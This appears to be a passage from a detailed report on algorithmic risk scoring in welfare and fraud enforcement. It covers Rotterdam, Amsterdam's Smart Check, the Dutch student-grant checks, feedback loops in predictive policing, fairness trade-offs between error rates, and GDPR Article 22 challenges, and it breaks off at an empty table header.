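WIRED showed how such effects add up for one person. On a list where the riskiest recipient is number 30,000, a typical 30-year-old man was number 16,815. Changing the man to a woman raised that number by 4,542. Adding two children raised it by another 2,134, the end of a long relationship by 3,267, and trouble paying bills by 1,959. The result was 28,717, above the 27,000 at which investigations began. The model combined 500 decision trees, each asking up to nine yes-or-no questions, so the effect of one answer depended on the others. The size of each increase therefore depends on the order of the changes, and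 no variable had a fixed weight like those in Cnaf's tables.

The method gives good evidence of how the model responded to a trait, but not of whether that response was accurate. The city withheld the labels, so the reporters could not check whether women or people with poor Dutch had broken rules more often, or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Some of the people they invented were also implausible, such as someone over 60 with a small child, and the training data did not resemble the welfare population. The reporters repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results, though in the comparison of real groups men were slightly more likely than women to be rated high-risk. The effect of changing sex alone appeared in both datasets, which makes it the safer finding.

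### Why Rotterdam stopped

The city's audit office had criticised the model two years before the journalists published. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* found that nobody could trace how the city had settled the ethical questions, and that recipients could not see what part the algorithm played in the decision to call them in. It warned that a variable for low literacy could bias the results and that the city had done too little to prevent this. It also found that Rotterdam did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than the methods they replaced. The city accepted all six recommendations.

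Rotterdam defended the model by saying it estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect fraud, according to a government reply to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. That is a fair description of any risk score, but one based on badly chosen cases can still send investigators to the wrong homes.

Rotterdam changed the model's variables four times to try to repair it before suspending it in 2021. That year, the city removed sex, psychological problems and several language variables but kept age, number of children and a mother's age at the birth of her first child, according to a table in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). If the city recorded age at first birth only for mothers, that variable would have restored much of the information about sex. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had also found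 bias that it could not eliminate.

### When checks create the evidence for more checks

Retraining on cases that a model selected can make an old imbalance permanent. For example, an agency might make 100 checks a year across two districts, where 10% of welfare recipients in each have broken a rule. Because of old tip-offs, it makes 60 of those checks in the first district. It picks people at random within each district. An analyst then identifies the district with more recorded violations, and the agency moves ten checks a year there.

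| Year | Checks, first district | Violations recorded | Checks, second district | Violations recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each year's figures seem to justify the previous decision, and by the fifth year the agency has no new information about the second district. The analyst mistakenly compares the number of violations instead of the rate per check, which was 10% in both districts for as long as the agency checked both.

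The outcome also depends on how the agency reallocates its staff. If it divided next year's checks in proportion to recorded violations, the split would stay at 60 to 40, so the imbalance would persist but not grow.

Rotterdam's data included investigations that found nothing, so its model could learn how often investigations found something as well as how many did. This makes the kind of runaway loop shown in the table less likely. A weaker loop is still possible, because people with low scores enter the training data only if the city picks them in some other way.

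### Oakland's drug crimes

The best-known demonstration of the loop comes from policing. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used the published algorithm of PredPol, which sells crime forecasts to police forces, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

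Lum and Isaac then simulated a feedback loop. They added 20% to the crimes recorded in an area whenever the algorithm sent police there, and fed the total into the next forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest widened steadily.

The first result assumes that a national survey describes Oakland and that people commit drug offences near home. Lum argued in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the second assumption is reasonable, since about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and most drug use happens indoors. The feedback result needs neither assumption, but it does assume that extra patrols produce extra records. Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure rather than measuring it.

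PredPol replied that it leaves drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That limits what the Oakland results can show about PredPol's customers, but by giving this reason PredPol also concedes that the problem is real for offences that police discover mainly by looking for them. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether software or human analysts chose the locations, as The Markup (2021) reports. Analysts may work from the same skewed records, so the study can compare software with people but does not test whether either is accurate.

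### How far the loop runs

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the feedback mathematically as draws from an urn. Each ball in the urn represents a recorded crime, red for one area and black for the other. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, that the police keep only a count of recorded crimes, and, in the simplest version, that nobody else reports crime.

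If the two areas have equal crime rates, each area's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. If those counts are 60 and 40, the first area's share will probably end up near 60%, however long the police go on collecting data. If the crime rates differ even slightly, all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate. With rates of 10% and 11%, that area should get only about 52% of them.

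Reports from residents change this a great deal. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the rates at which officers discover crime in the two areas, $r_A$ and $r_B$ the rates at which residents report it, and $w_d$ and $w_r$ the weights that the police give to each kind of record. The first area's long-run share of patrols, $x$, is then the solution between 0 and 1 of

$$x^2 - (1+\kappa)\,x + \lambda\kappa = 0, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r(r_A+r_B)}{w_d(d_B-d_A)}$$

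where $\lambda = r_A/(r_A+r_B)$ is the share it ought to get. With crime rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, $\kappa$ is 21 and $\lambda$ is 47.6%. The equation gives 46.4%. Ensign and colleagues stress that the error never quite disappears, but here it is only about one percentage point, compared with a total loss of patrols when police rely on their own discoveries.

That reassurance depends on residents everywhere reporting crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues themselves doubt. It is also of limited use to a benefits agency, because an overpayment, unlike a burglary, has no victim who would notice and report it. Apart from tips and data matches, the agency learns of overpayments mostly from its own checks.

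### Change after training

A model with perfect labels can still become outdated, either because different people enter the programme or because the same traits no longer predict the same errors. Lum and Isaac cite Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from web searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related queries to people who were not ill. Cnaf built its 11-variable model in response to such a change, the move to pre-filled declarations.

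A change in procedure can have the same effect. HMRC's pilot found 54% of the matches it investigated ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. The pilot had looked for absences over the previous 12 months, while the rollout data went back five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only later, because the proportion of claimants with a match had barely changed. The longer period made it more likely that a parent would lose child benefit over a trip taken before the child was born. HMRC attributes the fall to accepting confirmation by telephone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably made the check easier to pass. The data don't show how much each change contributed. The pilot's success rate was a poor guide to the rollout once HMRC had changed both the people it selected and the way it checked them.

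### What random checks can repair

The most direct fix for selective labels is to check some people at random and train on those cases, as Cnaf did with its 12,000 files. The IRS similarly audits roughly 15,000 randomly drawn returns a year, sampling some groups more heavily than others, and uses those audits to train one of its main scoring formulas. It excludes ordinary audits from that training data.

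Random checks don't fix the other errors. An investigator who misjudges people will misjudge a random sample too, and random checks don't correct a false flight record. Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) simulated nine years of IRS selection using past random audits. When they chose returns at random, 53% of the audits found less than $200, compared with 37% when they always chose the returns with the highest predicted yield.

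An agency can instead keep its targeted cases and correct for how it chose them. If person $i$ had probability $p_i$ of selection and the check found an amount $y_i$, then

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the average across all $N$ people, where $S$ is the set of people checked. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In the first year of the two-district example, dividing six violations by a 60% share of the checks and four by a 40% share gives ten in both cases, so the apparent difference vanishes. Ensign and colleagues propose a variant for software that an agency can't alter. If patrols go to an area 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover there before updating the model. In their simulations, this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the true ratio, though with a lot of noise.

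The correction works only if every person has a known chance of selection above zero. When a case starts with an anonymous tip, the person's chance of selection is unknown, and a strict cut-off gives everyone below it no chance at all. Rotterdam could not have repaired its tip-based cases this way. An agency has to give everyone a known chance of selection before it starts choosing cases.

Henderson and colleagues designed a method to do that, called Adaptive Bin Sampling. It predicts the yield of each return, sorts the returns into bins by predicted yield, and draws from the high-yield bins more often without excluding the rest. A setting controls how strongly it favours high predictions. They compared it with other methods with a budget of 600 audits a year, releasing results a year late to match the delay in real audits.

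| Method | Tax found | Bias in estimated average | Spread of estimates | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a 10% random share | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, best yield | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
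| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

An agency can thus remove nearly all the bias in its population estimate while giving up 5% to 7% of the tax it would otherwise find. But an estimate that is right on average and typically off by 25% or 31% is not much use to an agency that gets only one a year. When bias and spread are considered together, the simple 10% random share has the smallest typical error, about 10%. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method, because US agencies must produce statistically valid estimates of improper payments and a model-based figure is not guaranteed to be valid.

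Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions also found the most tax, even though the model was retrained on its own selections. This is evidence against the idea that feedback must ruin a model. But the simulation's conditions were favourable. The first two years of audits were entirely random, the pool of returns was itself a random sample, and the pool changed every year. Henderson and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in a larger population.

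Freezing a model, as Cnaf does, breaks the feedback loop, but it doesn't correct bias in the original labels, and it makes the model more likely to go out of date as the population changes. Ensign and Henderson both simulated models that retrain, so their results can't show how a frozen model would compare. Freezing makes most sense together with a small random sample every year. Officials could use the sample to see when the weights had gone out of date, and the model's own selections still wouldn't affect the weights.

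## Equal treatment and unequal error rates

An agency can use a random sample to find out how often its model is wrong about men and women, or about citizens and foreigners, but not to decide which of those differences it ought to remove. Amsterdam faced that choice with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city tested the model for bias before using it, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and dropped it that November.

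### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass the suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over this screening from the caseworkers. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid anything like the childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

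Smart Check used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can be proxies for ethnic origin. The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so officials could see what had raised a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". An enforcement official then checked whether it needed an investigation, according to *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

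Analysts trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

Amsterdam's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead but removed age from the model after the council objected.

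### One model, several error rates

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists individual records, so the city ran their tests itself and returned the totals. For the first version of the model, the totals gave these results:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
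| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Base rate (implied) | about 60% | about 47% |
| Share of investigation-worthy cases flagged (implied) | about 59% | about 44% |

Dividing the second row by the fourth gives the share of each group with nothing to investigate, and the remainder is the implied base rate. Among non-Dutch applicants, the wrongly flagged were 17.68% of the whole group and 43.88% of those with nothing to investigate, so about 40% had nothing to investigate and the implied base rate is about 60%. Both groups' base rates are far above 7%, so they probably describe the labelled cases the city used for testing, not its applicants in general.

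The model's errors were worse for Dutch applicants by one measure and for non-Dutch applicants by another. Among the applicants it flagged, Dutch applicants were more likely to have been flagged by mistake. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant as a Dutch one.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row, wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the false discovery rate was more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. The drawback is that the whole group includes people who did have something to investigate. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were only 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Even if the city had brought both groups to 15% on this measure, the false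 positive rate would still have been about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from the formula for precision in the first worked example. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, TPR (the true positive rate) for the share of its true cases that the model flags, and FPR for the false positive rate. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,\text{TPR}}$$

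and solving for the false positive rate gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{TPR}$$

For non-Dutch applicants, the three factors are about 1.48, 0.50 and 0.59, which multiply to 44%. For Dutch applicants they are 0.89, 0.66 and 0.44, which multiply to 26%.

If an agency makes precision and the true positive rate the same in two groups, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates must differ if the base rates do. With Amsterdam's base rates, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have to be 1.67 times the rate for Dutch applicants. When base rates differ, a model can equalise precision and both error rates (wrongly flagging people and missing true cases) only if it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

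This is arithmetic, so better engineering can't change it. But the base rates in the formula are only as accurate as the labels. Suppose that 47% of both groups really needed investigating, and that officials wrongly labelled about a quarter of the remaining non-Dutch applicants as needing it too. That alone would raise the measured base rate for non-Dutch applicants to 60%. If the model flagged these mislabelled people as often as those labelled correctly as needing investigation, its true false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would be about 47.5% rather than the measured 33%, leaving them worse off by that measure too.

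Nobody knows whether that happened. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found them more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, so the labels could be biased in the other direction. An agency that cites unequal base rates to defend unequal selection therefore needs to show how it measured those rates.

### Reweighting the training data

The city also tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked those it flagged. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city responded by changing how much each past case counted in training.

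Suppose officials had labelled 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants investigation-worthy, and 400 of 1,000 Western applicants. If nationality and label were unrelated, there would be 500 in each group. The standard method divides the expected number by the actual number to get each case's weight:

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 500/600 = 0.83 | 500/400 = 1.25 |
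| Western | 500/400 = 1.25 | 500/600 = 0.83 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so the model gains less from variables that mainly separate the two nationality groups. Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions, and the two groups then had almost the same share of wrongly flagged people. However, the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

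Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole and concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That is too strong. The identity shows that the gaps can't all be zero, but they can all shrink. Suppose a better variable let the first model flag another 30 investigation-worthy people per 1,000 Dutch applicants, and 10 fewer people wrongly per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants:

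| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| Share of true cases flagged | 14.8 | 8.4 |

The trade-off is much harder to avoid if an agency keeps the same scores and only moves the cut-offs. In Amsterdam, a higher cut-off for non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gap in false positive rates, but it would normally have widened the gap in false discovery rates because the group's weakest cases would no longer be flagged. Before accepting a wider gap in one rate to narrow the gap in the other, an agency should check whether better data or variables would narrow both.

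### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, with real consequences for the applicants. The pilot began in April or June (accounts differ) and ended that summer. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the reweighted model led to more than the caseworkers' method did, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

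The city's own account is more favorable. Openresearch Amsterdam, a municipal research platform, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. These accounts are hard to reconcile. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two methods on the same applications.

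"Inconclusive" may be a reasonable description of the evidence on bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people, the same 22% difference would be harder to dismiss as chance.

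A more likely explanation for the rise in investigations is that the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for the new applicants. More than half of the cases Smart Check was trained on were worth investigating, but among the new applicants the share was probably closer to 7%. A higher cut-off would have reduced investigations, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Perhaps the reweighting corrected for a link between nationality and label that was weaker among the new applicants.

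Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the project's managers had wanted about another year to test and refine it. The caseworkers who took the task back could not have provided that certainty either, given what the city's test had found about their errors.

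### What the law compares

*Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, defines the two kinds of discrimination that Dutch law distinguishes. Direct discrimination means treating someone differently from others in a comparable situation because of a protected trait, such as origin, sex or nationality. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice particularly disadvantages people with a protected trait without an objective justification, whether or not anyone intended the disadvantage.

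Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that under EU law, a justification needs a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary to achieve it. They cite a Spanish pension case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that treating part-time workers differently was indirect discrimination, since over 80% of them were women.

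The error rates matter at different stages of this test. Someone challenging a model like Smart Check, which did not use nationality as a variable, would probably start with the share of each group that it flagged, because being investigated is itself a disadvantage. The agency would then have to justify the difference. Preventing wrongful payments is a legitimate aim. To show that the score is an appropriate means, the agency needs evidence that it finds more errors than a random draw or a caseworker would. To show that the score is necessary, the agency must also address alternatives that find about as many errors with less disparity. Equal precision across groups would help show that the score is appropriate, but would do little to show that it is necessary.

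Avoiding one kind of discrimination can also risk causing the other. Amsterdam could have closed the gap in false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for non-Dutch applicants. But then two people with the same score could have been treated differently because of their nationality, which looks like direct discrimination against the Dutch applicant. Instead, the city used nationality only to weight past cases and applied the same cut-off to every new applicant. That is easier to defend, though it still changed the scores to help one group.

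Many traits are not protected grounds under equal treatment law. A student's type of education is not a protected ground under the Dutch Equal Treatment Act, as the minister told the Tweede Kamer (2024). A vocational student therefore can't rely on that Act merely because an agency investigates vocational students more than others. She may have a case if type of education is a proxy for ethnic origin, as it was in the agency's checks on student grants.

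### Student grants and three simple rules

The Dutch agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to June 2023 it gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 180, using fixed rules and no machine learning. Younger students, vocational students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. Officials worked down the list of scores and picked students for home visits, for example by skipping student houses and looking for students registered with relatives. Contractors visited about 26,800 students and found misuse in roughly a third of cases.

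DUO did not use nationality or origin. But vocational students and students living near their parents were more likely to have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. The non-profit Algorithm Audit measured the effect with group totals from the national statistics office. Its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares these students with students of Dutch origin among the roughly 250,000 recipients in 2014:

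| Stage | Students with a non-European migration background, relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Rated high-risk by the score | 2.0 times as likely |
| Picked by officials for a home visit | 6.2 times as likely |
| Visited, with no misuse found | 3.0 times as likely |

Most of the disparity arose after scoring, when officials chose among the students the rules had rated high-risk. They were 5.5 times as likely to pick those with a non-European background. The auditors found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and pointed to the work instructions as a possible cause. Officials who skip student houses and look for students living with relatives will visit some communities far more than others.

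Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be visited as students of Dutch origin, but only 3.0 times as likely to be visited without misuse being found, so their false discovery rate was about half as high. The audit's headline findings don't mention this. By that measure alone, the process was biased against students of Dutch origin. The lower rate might mean that misuse was more common among students with a non-European background, or that inspectors judged them more harshly. Algorithm Audit could not tell which, because the random samples were too small and it had no means of examining the visits themselves.

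Agencies often lack the data on ethnic origin needed for such comparisons. Holstege and colleagues tested a method that works without this data. It sorts people into clusters by their other characteristics and looks for clusters that the score rates very differently. In one cluster of DUO students, half were rated high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. The researchers estimated that 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. The method can point an auditor to vocational students who live near home, but the researchers still needed figures from the statistics office to identify them as disproportionately non-European.

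### Why DUO had no justification

A disparity this large could be lawful if DUO had good evidence for its criteria. It had checked 387 randomly chosen students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. According to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), these samples did not sufficiently support using age or type of education. Distance from parents did predict misuse, but only at certain distances. Together the samples contained only about 25 cases of misuse, so they could easily have missed a real effect of age or education. But DUO was responsible for finding out, and it ranked students by these criteria for 11 years without a sound basis.

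In March 2024 the minister concluded that the checks had been indirectly discriminatory and apologised. That finding relied on a study by the accountancy firm PwC, which had to infer students' backgrounds from their neighbourhoods. Figures published by the statistics office in May suggested a larger disparity. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found the scoring discriminatory and without objective justification, which made DUO's use of the data unlawful.

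In October 2024 a court in Overijssel annulled a decision against one student because DUO had obtained its evidence through discriminatory selection. The government then decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks, without waiting for students to sue. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) estimates that about 10,000 students will benefit and that this will cost €47 million, plus €14 million for administration. LINDA.'s *DUO begint met compensatie voor discriminatie rond studiebeurzen* reports that DUO has since begun compensating students.

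Some of these students had deliberately cheated, and the minister acknowledged that they would get their money back too. Because the selection was unlawful, DUO could not use the visits to support its determination, and it had no other evidence and could no longer collect any. By contrast, Robodebt claimants whose debts rested on accurate figures got nothing from the 2021 settlement.

### The argument for a lottery

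DUO has chosen students at random since June 2023. The minister called this a temporary measure, but there is a serious argument for keeping it:

1. An investigation is a burden, even for someone who has done nothing wrong.
2. An agency can investigate only a few people.
3. If the agency knows only that a person resembles others who broke the rules, she has as strong a claim to be left alone as anyone else against whom it has no evidence.
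4. When some people must bear a burden and all have equally strong claims to avoid it, each should have the same chance of bearing it.
5. The agency should therefore choose among them by lottery.

A lottery also avoids much of the conflict between error rates. If an agency draws 1% of people at random, it selects about 1% of those with something to find and 1% of those without, in every group. The false positive and false negative rates are then about equal across groups, whatever the base rates. Precision in each group equals that group's base rate, so false discovery rates still differ when base rates do, as the identity implies.

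The first two premises are fairly safe, though the first matters much less for a letter asking for a payslip than for a visit to someone's bedroom. Most disagreement is about the third. A defender of scoring would say that a 30% risk of misuse is a better reason to visit someone than a 3% risk, even if both figures come from other people's conduct. Supporters of a lottery can reply that an honest student can't lower her score by being honest, and that she is more likely to be visited because of what other students who live near their parents did. The premise doesn't cover people about whom the agency has specific evidence. If a student is registered at an address where nobody is allowed to live, DUO has a reason to check her that doesn't depend on her resemblance to others.

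Someone who accepts all of this can still object that a lottery finds far less misuse than risk-based selection. DUO's random checks found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017, while its risk-based process found it in 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. At those rates, 1,000 risk-based visits find about 370 cases and disturb about 630 students who have not been found to misuse anything. To find as many cases by lottery, DUO would need about 10,000 visits and would disturb about 9,600 such students. The minister cited both the lower detection rate and the greater disturbance when rejecting random checks as a long-term solution. The objection is strong because it rests on the same concern for innocent people as the first premise.

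However, it is weaker than the tenfold difference suggests. The higher rate comes from the whole process, including the officials' inspection of each file, so nobody knows how many detections DUO would lose if it dropped the score and still followed up specific evidence. The loss also depends on how accurate the score is. Rotterdam's model was only about one and a half times as accurate as a random draw, so a lottery there would have lost far fewer detections.

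### Lotteries within bands

An agency can also combine the two methods. In *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), Moon, Tamura and Guha suggest grouping people into broad bands by score and drawing lots within a band. They model two groups whose average risk differs by $\Delta$, and a score whose accuracy $\rho$ runs from 0 to 1. If an agency selects only people above a high cut-off $t$, the ratio $D$ between the groups' chances of selection approximately follows

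$$\ln D \approx t\,\rho\,\Delta + \text{constant}$$

The disparity therefore grows as the agency selects fewer people and as the score becomes more accurate. In a simulation with a gap of half a standard deviation, selecting the top 5% by a perfectly accurate score captured 7.4% of one group and 2.6% of the other. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the same model gives about 6.3% and 3.7%.

This gives only limited support for a lottery, because Moon and colleagues count every selection, whether or not the person broke a rule. A perfectly accurate score for rule-breaking would produce a large disparity if base rates differed, but it would not lead investigators to any innocent person. Their result matters most for enforcement when scores are accurate enough to concentrate checks on one group but still wrong about many of its members.

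A weighted lottery limits that concentration directly. Suppose 10% of recipients are in a high band where 15% misuse the grant, and 90% are in a low band where 2.5% do. The agency makes 1,000 visits and gives each person in the high band a set number of tickets for every one in the low band:

| Method | Cases found | Risk of a visit in the high band, relative to the low band |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | about 38 | 1 |
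| Three tickets | about 56 | 3 times |
| Ten tickets | about 91 | 10 times |
| High band only | 150 | no visits in the low band |

With three tickets, no innocent person faces more than three times the risk of any other, and no group's false positive rate is more than three times another's. But the agency finds almost two-thirds fewer cases than it would if it visited only the high band.

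## When a score counts as a decision, and what human review adds

When someone objects to a risk score, the agency usually replies that an official looked at the file before anyone opened an investigation. This is *human review*, the examination of a score or flagged file by an official who can depart from the score or flag. The reply matters legally in Europe because data-protection law there restricts decisions that a computer makes alone.

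### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are needed for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law to make decisions this way.

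The rule is easy to apply to a website that refuses a loan in two seconds, but much harder to apply to a ranking in which software computes a score, a manager sets a cutoff and an inspector opens a file. According to the legal scholar De Cooman, the main controversies about Article 22 include what counts as a "decision" when profiling has several stages and how human control affects whether a decision is solely automated.

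The EU's Court of Justice addressed both in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a bank had then refused the loan. If the bank made the only decision, SCHUFA had merely supplied a number. The court set three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision.
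2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, provided that whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could use Article 22 against the bank but not against SCHUFA, and only SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score.

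SCHUFA therefore makes it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official make the final decision. But the court did not specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly".

In one of the easier cases, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, some for low ratings and some for suspected fraud. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. Uber will appeal and says its policies include human review, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

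The Dutch authority treated a driver's temporary block on suspicion of fraud as a decision, so a decision need not be a final finding of wrongdoing. However, a blocked driver loses income at once, while a benefit recipient selected for a check may still receive payments.

### The challenge to Cnaf

The French case tests how far SCHUFA applies to selection. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the Cnaf director's refusal to withdraw the scoring system. The director had refused by not answering. Ten more organisations have since joined the original 15, and the coalition wants the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The exchange of written arguments was due to close at the end of January 2026, and a hearing was expected that spring, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's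 discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). No ruling is known so far.

The claimants' argument under Article 22 runs as follows:

1. Calculating a score can be a decision in EU law, even if French law would not call it one.
2. Software calculates Cnaf's scores without human involvement.
3. The score strongly influences which households the local offices check.
4. A check affects a household significantly.
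5. The score is therefore an automated decision under Article 22.

Nobody disputes the second premise, but Cnaf disputes the others. It says that only an administrative act can be a decision, that inspectors choose whom to check, and that opening a check has no significant effect.

Its argument against the first premise is weak. As La Quadrature du Net points out, "decision" in the GDPR is a term of EU law with its own meaning. The court also found that SCHUFA's score could be a decision, even though SCHUFA is a private company that performs no administrative acts.

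Cnaf could make a better argument from the gap in protection. SCHUFA passed its score to an unrelated bank, while Cnaf and the local offices belong to one network, so a recipient doesn't have to deal with one organisation that doesn't know how the score works and a separate one that won't explain it. The French court could limit the SCHUFA ruling to scores passed between separate organisations. But the wording of Article 22 doesn't require that limit, and it would let an agency avoid the rule by doing its own scoring.

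### Do inspectors choose?

The third premise is the hardest to settle. Inspectors work from what Cnaf calls "datamining lists", which contain the files with the highest scores in order. Cnaf says inspectors don't see the scores themselves. To show that they choose freely, it gave the court figures on how many households were checked in the 12 months after a score. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* uses the same figures to argue the opposite:

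| Risk score | Households checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
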